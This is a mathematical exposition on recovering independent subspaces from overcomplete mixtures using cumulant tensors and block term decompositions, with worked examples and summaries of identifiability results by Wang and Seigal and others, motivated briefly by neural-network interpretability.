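# Block term tensor decompositions and the identifiability of more subspaces than dimensions

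## Recovering more subspaces than there are dimensions

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering signals from their mixtures when the mixing is unknown. In the usual example, several microphones record several people talking in a room, and each microphone picks up every voice at a different strength. The best-known approach, independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that the voices are statistically independent and looks for a mixture of such voices that would account for the recordings. In its classical form, ICA needs at least as many microphones as voices and treats each voice as a single number at each moment. Both conditions can fail at once, because each source may consist of several numbers that depend on each other, and the sources together may have more dimensions than the recordings.

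This harder version matters to people who study the internals of neural networks. A layer of a language model turns each input token into an activation vector of d numbers, which may be a sum of far more than d features. Some of these features, such as a circle on which the days of the week lie in order, occupy more than one dimension.

### The sum model

A four-dimensional space can contain three planes, any two of which meet only at the origin. One example is the planes of all vectors of the form (a, b, 0, 0), (0, 0, a, b), and (a, b, a, b). In this example, each plane carries its own signal, and at every moment its pair (a, b) is a random point on the unit circle, independent of the other two planes. An observer sees only the sum of the three signals, which is a vector of four numbers. The task is to find the planes from a long list of these sums, even though the planes have six dimensions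 in total and the space has only four.

In general the model is

$$x = \sum_{g=1}^{R} A_g s_g .$$

Here x is the vector of d observed numbers, one for each sensor (a microphone, an electrode, or a coordinate of an activation vector). The random vector $s_g$ holds the L numbers in group g's signal, and $A_g$ is a d × L matrix whose columns span the group's subspace. The R groups are independent, but the coordinates within a group may depend on each other in any way. In the example, d = 4, R = 3 and L = 2. Placing the matrices $A_g$ side by side gives a d × RL matrix A, and stacking the vectors $s_g$ gives s, so x = As. The model is overcomplete when RL is larger than d.

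Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2007), in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, compare the same model to a cocktail party where groups of people talk about independent topics. Lahat, in *Second order multidimensional independent component analysis*, argues that when sources are dependent within groups but independent between them, each group amounts to a multidimensional component.

Independence between groups doesn't determine the model by itself. Any random vector x can be treated as a single group, with A the identity matrix and s = x, and any two independent groups can be combined into one larger group. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, say that independence gives no meaningful result without a further constraint, such as a limit on the dimensions. So a claim to have found the groups must include either a value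 of L or the requirement that no group splits further into independent parts.

The sum model differs from the union-of-subspaces model, in which each sample lies in only one subspace. If each sample came from just one of the three planes above, a clustering method could find the planes directly, since two points determine a plane and a third confirms it. Under the sum model, a sample lies in one of the planes with probability zero. The two models are close when the groups are independent and usually inactive. If each of the three groups is active 5% of the time, about 14% of samples are nonzero, and 95% of those contain exactly one group. But with a thousand groups, each active 1% of the time, a typical sample contains ten active groups, so samples can't be clustered by plane.

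### Cumulants

When independent signals add, their variances add. Cumulants extend this property to higher orders. Their definition starts from the moment generating function $E[e^{t^\top x}]$, a function of a vector t of d numbers. Its logarithm is the cumulant generating function,

$$K_x(t) = \log E\left[e^{t^\top x}\right],$$

and the cumulant of order r with indices $i_1, \dots, i_r$ is the derivative of $K_x$ with respect to $t_{i_1}, \dots, t_{i_r}$ at t = 0. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones the covariances. For variables with mean zero the fourth-order cumulant is

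$$\kappa_{ijkl} = E[x_i x_j x_k x_l] - E[x_i x_j]E[x_k x_l] - E[x_i x_k]E[x_j x_l] - E[x_i x_l]E[x_j x_k].$$

If x and y are independent, the moment generating function of x + y is the product of their moment generating functions, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every derivative is a sum too. A moment generating function can be infinite for heavy-tailed distributions, but the characteristic function exists for every distribution. Comon and De Lathauwer start from the characteristic function in their chapter of the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications* (2009), edited by Comon and Jutten.

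A numerical example with two sources illustrates the additions. Let $s_1$ be +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. Let $s_2$ be 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. Let $g$ be a standard Gaussian independent of both.

| Variable | Variance | Fourth moment | Fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| $s_1 + s_2$ | 2 | 11 | −1 |
| g | 1 | 3 | 0 |
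| $s_1 + s_2 + g$ | 3 | 26 | −1 |

The fourth moments don't add (1 + 4 is not 11), but the fourth cumulants do. Adding the Gaussian raises the variance without changing the fourth cumulant. The cumulant generating function of a Gaussian is a polynomial of degree two, so all its higher derivatives are zero. Gaussian noise with any covariance therefore contributes nothing to exact cumulants above order two.

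Conversely, a distribution whose cumulants all vanish from some order onwards is Gaussian, but a single vanishing cumulant is not enough. For example, a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and $\pm\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each has variance 1 and fourth moment 3. Its fourth cumulant is therefore zero, like that of a Gaussian, but its sixth cumulant is −6.

Cumulants also follow linear maps in a simple way. Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by $c^4$, and for vectors each index picks up one factor of the mixing matrix. Put two sensors on the two sources, with $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$. The sensors are uncorrelated and have variance 2 each, so their covariance matrix is the same as that of two unmixed sources. At fourth order the mixing does leave a trace:

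$$\kappa_{1111} = \kappa_{1122} = \kappa_{2222} = -2 + 1 = -1, \qquad \kappa_{1112} = \kappa_{1222} = -2 - 1 = -3.$$

A cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two sets that are independent of each other. The cumulants of s in the sum model are therefore zero unless all their indices belong to one group. Garrote-López and Stephenson also prove the converse, and their proof needs the cross-cumulants of every order to vanish. For example, the two coordinates of a uniformly random point on the unit circle are uncorrelated but not independent, and $\kappa_{1122} = -1/8$.

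This property also distinguishes the sum model from the union model. If exactly one of two sources is active in each sample, each with probability one half and with values +1 and −1, then $s_1^2 s_2^2$ is always zero and $\kappa_{1122} = 0 - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = -\tfrac14$. Sources that are active only one at a time are dependent, so their cumulants don't split into one part for each source.

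### Tensors and two ways to take them apart

Here, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor of order two. The fourth-order cumulants of d variables form a d × d × d × d tensor. This tensor is symmetric, meaning that reordering an entry's indices doesn't change its value, so in the two-sensor example the sixteen entries have at most five distinct values.

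Flattening rearranges a tensor as a matrix. For a fourth-order cumulant tensor the pair (i, j) indexes the rows and the pair (k, l) the columns, which gives a d² × d² matrix, the quadricovariance. With the pairs in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the two-sensor example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 & -3 & -1 \\ -3 & -1 & -1 & -3 \\ -3 & -1 & -1 & -3 \\ -1 & -3 & -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has rank two, equal to the number of sources. The rank of a flattening can exceed d, unlike that of a d × d covariance matrix, and recovering more sources than sensors depends on this.

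A rank-one tensor is an outer product of vectors: its entry at (i, j, k, l) is $u_i v_j w_k z_l$. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it, and the sum itself is its rank-one decomposition, which the literature also calls canonical polyadic. It is convenient here to write a symmetric tensor as a polynomial, by multiplying each entry by the matching variables $t_i t_j t_k t_l$ and adding everything up. The two-sensor tensor turns into

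$$-2\,(t_1 + t_2)^4 + (t_1 - t_2)^4 .$$

Each term comes from one source. Its coefficient is the source's fourth cumulant, and the numbers inside the bracket are the source's column of the mixing matrix. No other pair of directions produces this tensor. The covariance matrix does not determine the directions, since $2t_1^2 + 2t_2^2$ equals $(t_1 + t_2)^2 + (t_1 - t_2)^2$ and the corresponding sum of squares for any other pair of perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{2}$.

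Groups with several dimensions need a second notion of size. Fix all the indices of a tensor except one and let that one run: the resulting list of numbers is a fibre. The multilinear rank gives, for each index position, the dimension of the space that the fibres span. For matrices these numbers are the row rank and the column rank, which always agree with each other and with the ordinary rank, but for tensors the notions come apart. The circle group makes a good test case. Its fourth cumulant, as a polynomial, is

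$$-\tfrac{3}{8}\,(t_1^2 + t_2^2)^2 .$$

Placing the quartic $(t_1^2 + t_2^2)^2$ in the first plane of the four-dimensional example gives a tensor with 256 entries, nonzero only where every index is 1 or 2. Every fibre lies in the plane, so the multilinear rank is (2, 2, 2, 2). The rank is three, because writing the quartic as a sum of fourth powers takes three directions at 60 degrees to each other. Any such triple works, so a decomposition into rank-one terms returns three arbitrary directions for a source that has no preferred direction. Only the plane they span is the same in every solution.

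The block term decomposition keeps the plane and gives up on the directions. It writes a tensor as a sum of terms that each have low multilinear rank. For the sum model the terms are the groups: group g contributes a tensor built from $A_g$, once for each index, and a core $C_g$ of size L × L × L × L that holds the fourth cumulants of $s_g$. The three planes together give

$$-\tfrac{3}{8}\left[(t_1^2 + t_2^2)^2 + (t_3^2 + t_4^2)^2 + \big((t_1 + t_3)^2 + (t_2 + t_4)^2\big)^2\right],$$

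one block for each plane, with the same core in all three.

Much of the theory concerns a simpler, third-order version in which each term is the outer product of a vector and a matrix of rank L. For instance, the vector (1, 2) and the 2 × 2 identity matrix give a tensor of multilinear rank (1, 2, 2) whose two slices are the identity and twice the identity. Yang (2013), in *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions*, calls such a decomposition essentially unique when one can only reorder terms of equal size and move a scale factor between the vector and the matrix. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) defines uniqueness to mean that any two decompositions differ only in the order of the terms. The definitions agree, because moving a scale factor within a term doesn't change the term. However, the two papers use "partial" uniqueness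 differently. Yang uses it to mean that finitely many decompositions exist, whereas the 2018 paper uses it for cases in which some part of the decomposition, such as the set of vectors, is unique.

### Where the ideas come from

The fourth-order approach to identifying more sources than sensors goes back to Cardoso (1991), whose *Super-symmetric decomposition of the fourth-order cumulant tensor* related the symmetries of four-index arrays to their rank and used this connection to derive an algebraic method. *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, by De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), gave explicit limits on the number of sources, which grow roughly with the square of the number of sensors. In separate work on groups of components, Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, observed that ICA has a unique solution when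 stated in terms of one-dimensional subspaces. He then extended it to subspaces of higher dimension and illustrated the idea on heart recordings. De Lathauwer (2008), in *Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms*, introduced decompositions of tensors into smaller blocks and derived conditions for their uniqueness. His talk *Tucker Compression, Parallel Factor Analysis and Block Term Decompositions* presented them as a common framework for two older tools, the rank-one decomposition and the approximation of a tensor by one of low multilinear rank.

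### What a recovery can contain

Even perfect information about x doesn't determine the order of the groups or the basis inside each group. For any invertible L × L matrix M, replacing $A_g$ by $A_g M^{-1}$ and $s_g$ by $M s_g$ leaves their product, and so x, unchanged. Szabó and colleagues give exactly these two ambiguities for groups that fit into the available dimensions. Both remain when the groups don't fit, so the most one can recover is the set of subspaces. Two people who recover the same plane will generally report different pairs of vectors, so a comparison has to use the planes those vectors span.

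In the overcomplete case, one also can't recover the source values. In the example, adding any pair $(u, v)$ to the third group's signal and subtracting it from the first and the second leaves the observed vector $(s_1 + s_3,\ s_2 + s_3)$ unchanged. Wang and Seigal (2024) make the same distinction for one-dimensional sources in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. With more sources than sensors, one can no longer recover the sources but may still recover the mixing matrix.

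Knowing more about the sources can undo part of this. If the observer knows the planes and that each signal lies on the unit circle, there are four equations for three unknown angles, and (u, v) generally has to be zero. Sparse signals, or signals with a few possible values, can help in a similar way. But no linear map can recover the signals in the overcomplete case, so ICA can't invert A as it normally would.

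Even the distributions of the sources can be ambiguous. Comon and De Lathauwer's chapter in Comon and Jutten has an example with four non-Gaussian sources and two sensors, both with Gaussian noise. Counting the noise as part of the first two sources or as part of the other two gives the same result at the sensors. The four directions are the same either way, but the amount of Gaussian variance along each one differs.

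### Four levels of recoverability

"The subspaces are recoverable" can mean four different things, and results at one level often get quoted at another.

1. The subspaces are identifiable from the distribution if only one set of them, up to order, agrees with the exact distribution of x.
2. They are identifiable from one cumulant if the exact cumulant tensor of a stated order, say the fourth, is already enough.
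3. They are computable if an algorithm finds them from the exact tensor in reasonable time.
4. They are estimable from n samples if n observations bring the estimate within a stated error with a stated probability.

The second level implies the first, since the distribution determines its cumulants. The reverse fails for the variable with values 0 and $\pm\sqrt{3}$ from above. Such a source adds nothing to the fourth cumulant of x, so no analysis of that tensor can find its direction, though the sixth cumulant still depends on it.

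Knowing that a decomposition is unique also doesn't give an algorithm for computing it. Comon and De Lathauwer point out that the proof of Kruskal's condition, the classical guarantee for rank-one decompositions, isn't constructive, while the proof of another condition they discuss gives an algorithm. An estimated tensor may also have no best approximation by a fixed number of rank-one terms, in which case a fitting program can keep improving its fit while some entries of the factors grow without limit.

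The gap between the first level and the fourth can be very large. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) mix ten independent sources into two sensors along directions 18 degrees apart. The estimator is given the number of sources, their common distribution, the spacing and the strength of the mixing, and only has to find the angle by which the whole set of directions is rotated. The distribution of x determines that angle up to the 18-degree spacing, so the problem passes at the first level. It fails at the second level for the fourth cumulant, which is 0.6 for the projection of x onto any unit vector. No cumulant below order 20 depends on the rotation.

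Suppose the error must stay below 4.5 degrees with probability at least 75%, where a random guess would succeed half the time. Xiao and colleagues calculate from their lower bound that any method needs about 60.3 million observations. Their upper bound for the same inputs is about 15 billion. With two sensors, the required number of observations grows exponentially with the number of sources.

This example is deliberately extreme. Equal spacing and identical sources make the low-order cumulants cancel exactly, whereas the rotation of a fan with uneven gaps would generally be detectable at fourth order. The figure of 60 million therefore does not predict the sample size other mixtures need. But the example shows that we cannot infer the required sample size from an identifiability theorem, even when x is plainly non-Gaussian and only one number is unknown.

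## Identifying more one-dimensional sources than sensors

When every group has a single coordinate (L = 1), the sum model reduces to x = As, with R independent scalar sources and a d × R mixing matrix A. The columns $a_1, \dots, a_R$ are directions in the space of activation vectors, which we want to recover up to order and scale. The largest R for which this works depends on how much of the distribution of x the observer uses and whether any source is Gaussian.

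### Why fourth powers do what squares cannot

Each index of a cumulant picks up one factor of the mixing matrix, and any cumulant that mixes independent sources is zero. The fourth cumulant of x is therefore a sum of R terms, one for each source:

$$\kappa_{ijkl} = \sum_{g=1}^{R} \lambda_g\, a_{ig} a_{jg} a_{kg} a_{lg},$$

where $a_{ig}$ is the entry of A for sensor i and source g, and $\lambda_g$ is the fourth cumulant of source g. Written as a polynomial in t, this is $\sum_g \lambda_g (a_g \cdot t)^4$. The same expansion at second order gives the covariance as $\sum_g \sigma_g^2 (a_g \cdot t)^2$, with $\sigma_g^2$ the variance of source g.

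In the two-sensor example in the previous section, the fourth powers determined the directions but the squares did not. In general, if B is the matrix with columns $\sigma_g a_g$, the covariance is $BB^\top$, and BQ gives the same covariance for any R × R rotation Q. The covariance therefore cannot determine the directions of two or more sources, however many sensors there are.

Counting numbers shows how much room the fourth order adds. With three sensors, a covariance matrix has 6 distinct entries and a symmetric fourth-order tensor has 15. Each source takes up d numbers, d − 1 for its direction and one for its weight, so four sources take up 12. In their chapter in Comon and Jutten, Comon and De Lathauwer turn this count into a necessary condition for uniqueness, which at fourth order is

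$$R \le \frac{(d+3)(d+2)(d+1)}{24}.$$

The limit grows with the cube of d. But counting equations and unknowns can only rule uniqueness out, so proving uniqueness requires other arguments.

### The whole distribution, with no Gaussian source

An observer who knows the exact distribution of x can use cumulants of every order at once, so R has no upper limit. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) shows that if no source is Gaussian, A is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are collinear. For example, A is identifiable with a thousand non-Gaussian sources and two sensors if the sources all have different directions.

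Collinear columns fail because their sources reach the sensors only as a weighted sum, which could equally well be one source. To see why nothing else can go wrong, suppose that a second mixing matrix, with columns $b_k$, produces the same distribution, and that $a_1$ is not collinear with any $b_k$. The logarithms of the characteristic functions must then agree near the origin:

$$\sum_g \psi_g(a_g \cdot u) = \sum_k \varphi_k(b_k \cdot u).$$

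If a vector h is perpendicular to $b_1$ but not to $a_1$, replacing u by u + h and subtracting the original equation cancels the term with $b_1$, since $b_1 \cdot (u + h) = b_1 \cdot u$. Repeating this for every direction other than $a_1$ removes the other terms and leaves a repeated difference of $\psi_1$ that equals zero, so $\psi_1$ must be a polynomial. A variable whose log characteristic function is a polynomial must be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption. Extra sources only add rounds of subtraction, so the argument works for any number of them. Comon and De Lathauwer use the same cancellation to prove a related theorem for two sensors.

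*Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2005) extended the conditions to complex-valued sources. Both theorems assume the exact distribution is known. The ten sources in two sensors from the previous section satisfy the condition, but locating them takes tens of millions of samples.

### Two Gaussian sources always break uniqueness

A Gaussian source affects the distribution of x only through its mean and variance. Two Gaussian sources with unit variance and columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ therefore contribute only the matrix $a_1a_1^\top + a_2a_2^\top$ to the covariance of x. Replacing the columns with $\cos\theta\, a_1 + \sin\theta\, a_2$ and $-\sin\theta\, a_1 + \cos\theta\, a_2$ leaves that matrix unchanged for every θ. This is why the noise in the previous section's example could belong to either of two pairs of sources. Equal Gaussian noise along the two axes is also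 Gaussian noise along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so no amount of data can show which pair produced it.

Only the Gaussian part is affected. A theorem in Comon and De Lathauwer's chapter states that x splits into a non-Gaussian mixture and a Gaussian one, and that the columns of the non-Gaussian mixing matrix are unique. Gaussian noise with an unknown covariance therefore doesn't prevent identifying the non-Gaussian directions, at least when the distribution of x is known exactly.

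### One Gaussian source

When exactly one source is Gaussian, its column can still be ambiguous, even though there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with. A non-Gaussian source can be the sum of a non-Gaussian variable and an independent Gaussian one, and this Gaussian part can move from one source to another.

Wang and Seigal call A identifiable if its columns are unique for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian among them. They showed that a matrix A with no collinear columns $a_1, \dots, a_R$ is identifiable if and only if the linear combinations of the matrices $a_g a_g^\top$ include no rank-one matrix $bb^\top$ except multiples of these R matrices.

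The proof starts from the uniqueness of the non-Gaussian columns, which leaves only the Gaussian column $a_R$ in doubt. If another column b could replace it, the log characteristic functions of the two models would have to agree, and comparing their quadratic parts gives

$$bb^\top = a_R a_R^\top + \sum_{g<R} c_g\, a_g a_g^\top$$

for some numbers $c_g$. Under the condition, b must then be a multiple of an existing column. It can't be a multiple of a non-Gaussian one, since the new matrix has no collinear columns either, so it is a multiple of $a_R$.

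Conversely, if such an equation holds for a new direction b, Wang and Seigal construct two indistinguishable models from the same non-Gaussian variables. If $c_g$ is positive, they add a Gaussian of variance $c_g$ to source g of the first model. If it is negative, they add a Gaussian of variance $|c_g|$ to source g of the second. The Gaussian parts then have equal covariance, so x has the same distribution in both models.

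All cumulants of a Gaussian above order two are zero, so an exchange between the Gaussian parts of the sources only has to leave the covariance unchanged. This is why the condition involves only second powers of the columns, even though the method is higher-order.

### An example that fails and one that passes

Let A have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The vector b = (1, 2) satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

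so A fails the condition. Wang and Seigal make the failure concrete with exponential variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ and standard Gaussians $r_1$ and $r_2$, all independent. Suppose the sensors record

$$x_1 = s_1 + r_1 + r_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + 2r_2 .$$

One explanation has the sources $s_1$, $s_2 - r_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$, mixed by the columns of A. Another has the sources $s_1 + r_1$, $s_2$ and $r_2$, mixed by the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). In each case the three sources are independent and only the last is Gaussian.

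The ambiguity requires a non-Gaussian source that contains an independent Gaussian part. For this A, with the Gaussian along (1, 1), any replacement column must be a multiple of (t, 1/t), with coefficients $c_1 = t^2 - 1$ and $c_2 = 1/t^2 - 1$. One of these is positive unless t = ±1. A positive coefficient means that the corresponding original source contains an independent Gaussian part, which a bounded source can't. The column (1, 1) is therefore unique if both non-Gaussian sources are bounded. A failed test means that identifiability fails for some source distributions, but it may still hold for a particular set of sources.

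Wang and Seigal's passing example has six sources and four sensors. The first four columns of its mixing matrix A lie along the four coordinate axes, and the last two are (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1).

They checked it with a computer algebra program, but it is small enough to check by hand. Suppose $bb^\top$ is a combination of the six matrices with coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_6$. Comparing the entries off the diagonal gives

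$$b_1b_4 = 0,\quad b_1b_2 = b_1b_3 = c_5,\quad b_2b_4 = b_3b_4 = c_6,\quad b_2b_3 = c_5 + c_6 .$$

If $b_1 \neq 0$, then $b_4 = 0$ and $c_6 = 0$, so $b_2 = b_3$ and $b_1b_2 = b_2^2$. Either $b_2 = 0$ and b lies along the first column, or $b_1 = b_2 = b_3$ and b lies along the fifth. Similarly, if $b_4 \neq 0$, b lies along the fourth or the sixth column. If $b_1 = b_4 = 0$, then $c_5 = c_6 = 0$ and $b_2b_3 = 0$, so b lies along the second or the third column. In every case b lies along a column of A, so A is identifiable.

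### The threshold for generic mixing

Checking a large matrix this way means solving a system of quadratic equations. Wang and Seigal know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it, and they cite a lower bound on the order of $2^d$ for numerical solution. They therefore also prove a rule that needs only the size of the matrix. For generic A, identifiability holds whenever

$$R \le \frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

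The number comes from comparing dimensions. The symmetric d × d matrices form a space of dimension d(d+1)/2, in which the rank-one matrices form a curved surface of dimension d. The linear combinations of R generic matrices $a_ga_g^\top$ form a subspace of dimension R. If R + d is at most d(d+1)/2, this subspace generically meets the surface only along the R lines spanned by the matrices $a_ga_g^\top$.

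With one source above the threshold, whether identifiability is possible depends on d. The subspace and the surface then meet along exactly $2^{d-1}$ lines, counting complex ones. R of these are the columns, and any others that are not real come in conjugate pairs. With four sensors and seven sources there are eight lines. Seven are columns, and the eighth has no partner, so it must be real and identifiability always fails. With six sensors and sixteen sources there are 32 lines, and identifiability holds only if the sixteen that are not columns are all non-real. Wang and Seigal show that both outcomes have positive probability, and they leave the size of those probabilities as an open problem.

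A generic matrix is not identifiable if the number of sources exceeds the threshold by two or more, or if it exceeds the threshold by one and the number of sensors d leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. If it exceeds the threshold by one and the remainder is 2 or 3, a generic matrix can be identifiable or not, except that it is always identifiable with two sensors and two sources or with three sensors and four sources.

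The generic result does not cover some matrices that could well occur in practice. A matrix fails the condition for any d if three of its columns lie in one plane, because the three matrices formed from those columns already span every symmetric matrix on that plane. Wang and Seigal also construct a matrix with four rows and eight columns that passes, although the generic limit is six columns. They show that passing matrices can converge to a failing one. For example, a matrix with the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, t) may pass for every t ≠ 0, but it fails at t = 0 because these columns then lie in one plane. Such a matrix passes even when t is very small, but one can infer little from this about how precisely its Gaussian column can be located.

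A test that takes less computation can confirm that a specific matrix A is identifiable, but cannot show that it is not. Wang and Seigal show that a combination $\sum_g c_g a_ga_g^\top$ has rank one or less exactly when the products $c_gc_h$, for all pairs g < h, solve a linear system built from the 2 × 2 minors of A. If the system has only the zero solution, at most one coefficient can be nonzero, so A is identifiable. In the four-by-six example, the system has 21 equations in 15 unknowns and rank 15, so the matrix is identifiable.

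### The fourth cumulant alone

Suppose the observer has only the exact fourth cumulant of the observations, and every source has a nonzero fourth cumulant. The columns are unique if the tensor has only one decomposition into R fourth powers. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven proved that this holds for generic columns at nearly every R below the counting limit (d+3)(d+2)(d+1)/24. *Decomposition algorithms for tensors and polynomials* (Laface, Massarenti and Rischter, 2021) restates the theorem with its three exceptions. The only fourth-order exception is eight sources in four sensors, where the tensor has exactly two decompositions. If one of them is real, the other may contain complex directions, so a real problem of this size can still have a unique real solution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

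The bound has to be strict, because counting parameters is misleading at three, four and five sensors. With three sensors, five sources do not have a unique decomposition, even though their 15 parameters match the 15 distinct cumulants. Flattening the tensor and removing repeated rows and columns gives a 6 × 6 matrix, which has rank at most five for five sources but rank six for a generic symmetric tensor. Tensors with five sources therefore fill a set of only 14 dimensions, and each has infinitely many decompositions.

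| Sensors d | Guaranteed for generic A with one Gaussian source | Guaranteed from the fourth cumulant alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 45 | 71 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 44,212 |
| 768 | 294,528 | 19,022,176 |

The count in the middle column includes the Gaussian source, whose direction must be determined from the covariance. The count in the right-hand column applies when no source is Gaussian. Both counts are for exact quantities and generic columns.

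The number d(d−1)/2 also matters when no source is Gaussian. The columns of the flattening are combinations of the matrices $a_ga_g^\top$, so an observer can look for rank-one matrices in the space the columns span. Laface and colleagues call this the classical catalecticant method, and their condition for it to work on generic fourth-order tensors reduces to R ≤ d(d−1)/2. Above that number, the tensor can still have a unique decomposition, but the rank-one matrices in the span no longer identify it. With 100 sensors, uniqueness holds but the method fails for 4,951 to 44,212 sources.

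### Wang and Seigal's experiments

Wang and Seigal's algorithm follows the logic of the theorem. It decomposes the fourth cumulant to find the R − 1 non-Gaussian columns, then searches the span of their outer products and the covariance matrix for one more rank-one matrix, which gives the Gaussian column. They prove that the exact covariance matrix and fourth cumulant are enough for generic A with R ≤ d(d−1)/2, provided that the non-Gaussian sources have nonzero fourth cumulants. The search is a numerical minimization from a random starting point, so it can stop at a wrong answer.

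The algorithm was tested on exact cumulants with six to nine sensors, using 1,000 random problems for each combination of d and R. The non-Gaussian sources had variance 1 and fourth cumulant 6, like a standard exponential variable. The error was the root mean square distance between matched unit columns, where perpendicular columns are about 1.41 apart. Errors were low up to the predicted thresholds of 16, 22, 28 and 36 sources for six, seven, eight and nine sensors, and rose beyond them. With six and seven sensors, the error rose slightly at the threshold, where the theory predicts that some matrices fail.

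With six sensors, Wang and Seigal found that the error fell as they increased the variance of the Gaussian source from 0.01 to 100. Raising the limit on search steps to 500,000 made the results less sensitive to this variance, which suggests that part of the error came from the optimizer. When they replaced exact cumulants with sample estimates, the error fell with more samples for both exponential sources and Student t sources with five degrees of freedom. The Student t case is demanding because these sources have no finite eighth moment, so the sample fourth moment has infinite variance.

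For the image experiment, Wang and Seigal converted 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, to greyscale. They cut the centre of each into sixteen patches of 7 × 7 pixels, split the 800,000 patches into two halves, and fitted a mixing matrix with 49 rows and 114 columns to each half. The 114 recovered patterns looked alike in the two fits, and the two Gaussian columns had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This agreement is good evidence that 400,000 samples give a stable answer at this size, which is far below the threshold of 1,176 sources. It isn't evidence that image patches really are sums of 114 independent sources, since a stable procedure can give the same answer twice even if the model is wrong.

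The protein experiment, which measured 11 proteins in single cells under 13 experimental conditions, had only one more source than sensors. In the model, each protein could depend linearly on the others and had its own non-Gaussian noise, and all the proteins shared one Gaussian source, giving an 11 × 12 mixing matrix. Wang and Seigal split the data from each condition in half and compared the columns for the Gaussian source across 1,000 runs. These columns agreed more closely than those of random matrices, and two proteins, praf and pmek, appeared most often among the three largest entries. Here too, the check measures consistency because the true Gaussian source is unknown.

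### What sixth-order cumulants add

The expansion at the start of this section works at any order, so the sixth cumulant is a sum of sixth powers weighted by the sources' sixth cumulants. Albera, Ferréol and colleagues (2004), in *Blind Identification of Overcomplete MixturEs of sources (BIOME)*, built a family of algorithms on even orders from four upwards. Their sixth-order version arranges the cumulants of x in a d³ × d³ matrix. For real data this matrix factors as

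$$C_6 = A_3 Z A_3^\top,$$

where the column of $A_3$ for source g holds all products of three entries of $a_g$, and Z is a diagonal matrix of the sources' sixth cumulants. If these all have the same sign, $C_6$ or its negative has a square root, which equals $A_3|Z|^{1/2}$ up to an unknown rotation.

To find the rotation, the algorithm splits the square root into d blocks. Each block contains the same matrix $A_2$, whose columns hold the products of two entries of $a_g$. The blocks differ only in which row of A scales those columns. Multiplying the pseudo-inverse of one block by another block cancels $A_2$ and leaves a matrix that the unknown rotation diagonalizes. Doing this for all pairs of blocks determines the rotation, and with it $A_3$ and A.

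The cancellation works only if the columns of $A_2$ are linearly independent, which for real data limits R to d(d+1)/2. The same steps applied to the fourth cumulant use A in place of $A_2$, which limits R to d. BIOME therefore needs the sixth-order cumulant when there are more sources than sensors. This requirement comes from the algorithm, since the fourth cumulant often determines more than d columns of A, and other algorithms, such as FOOBI, can extract them.

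The fourth cumulant is insufficient for any method in two situations. The first is when a source's fourth cumulant is zero, as with the three-valued variable in the previous section, whose sixth cumulant is nonzero. The second is when there are too many sources. With three sensors, seven generic real sources exceed the fourth-order limit of four, but at sixth order uniqueness is guaranteed for up to eight. With two sensors, an even order r allows up to r/2 sources, so ten sources need order 20, the order at which the rotation of the ten-source fan first appeared.

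Albera and colleagues simulated seven sources with three sensors. Seven is the most sources their sixth-order method can handle with the circular antenna array they chose. The signals were complex-valued, for which the limits differ somewhat from those for real signals, and the noise was 20 decibels below the signals. The best variant needed about 600 samples to estimate all seven columns with an average error of at most 0.05. The error is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated columns, so 0.05 corresponds to roughly 13 degrees. Albera and colleagues point out that this result contradicts the common view that higher-order methods converge slowly.

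But their sources took four equally likely values of the same magnitude, which makes high-order averages easier to estimate. The sampling variance of a sixth moment depends on the twelfth moment, so sources with rare, large values would need far more data. The assumption that all sixth cumulants have the same sign is natural when the sources are all radio signals of the same kind, but harder to justify for a mixture of different kinds of sources.

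In *Blind underdetermined mixture identification by joint canonical decomposition of HO cumulants*, Karfoul, Albera and Birot (2010) weakened the sign assumption by using the order of the samples in time. They compute sixth-order cumulants between x and copies of x at several delays. Each delay gives an array with the same columns but different weights, and stacking the arrays produces a third-order tensor whose rank-one decomposition gives the columns. If the sources' cumulants don't all share a sign, a suitable combination of the arrays can still have the positive weights that the square root requires. Karfoul and colleagues report that the method handles more sources than earlier cumulant methods. The sources must be correlated with their own past in different ways, so the method doesn't work on samples that are independent in time, whose delayed cumulants are all zero.

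## Writing a group of dependent sources as one block

The methods in the previous section look for single columns of A and require the sources to be independent of each other. When sources depend on each other within groups, the cumulants of x still split, but into one piece for each group.

### One quartic for each group

Choose a vector t and project x onto it. The projection is a sum of R independent numbers,

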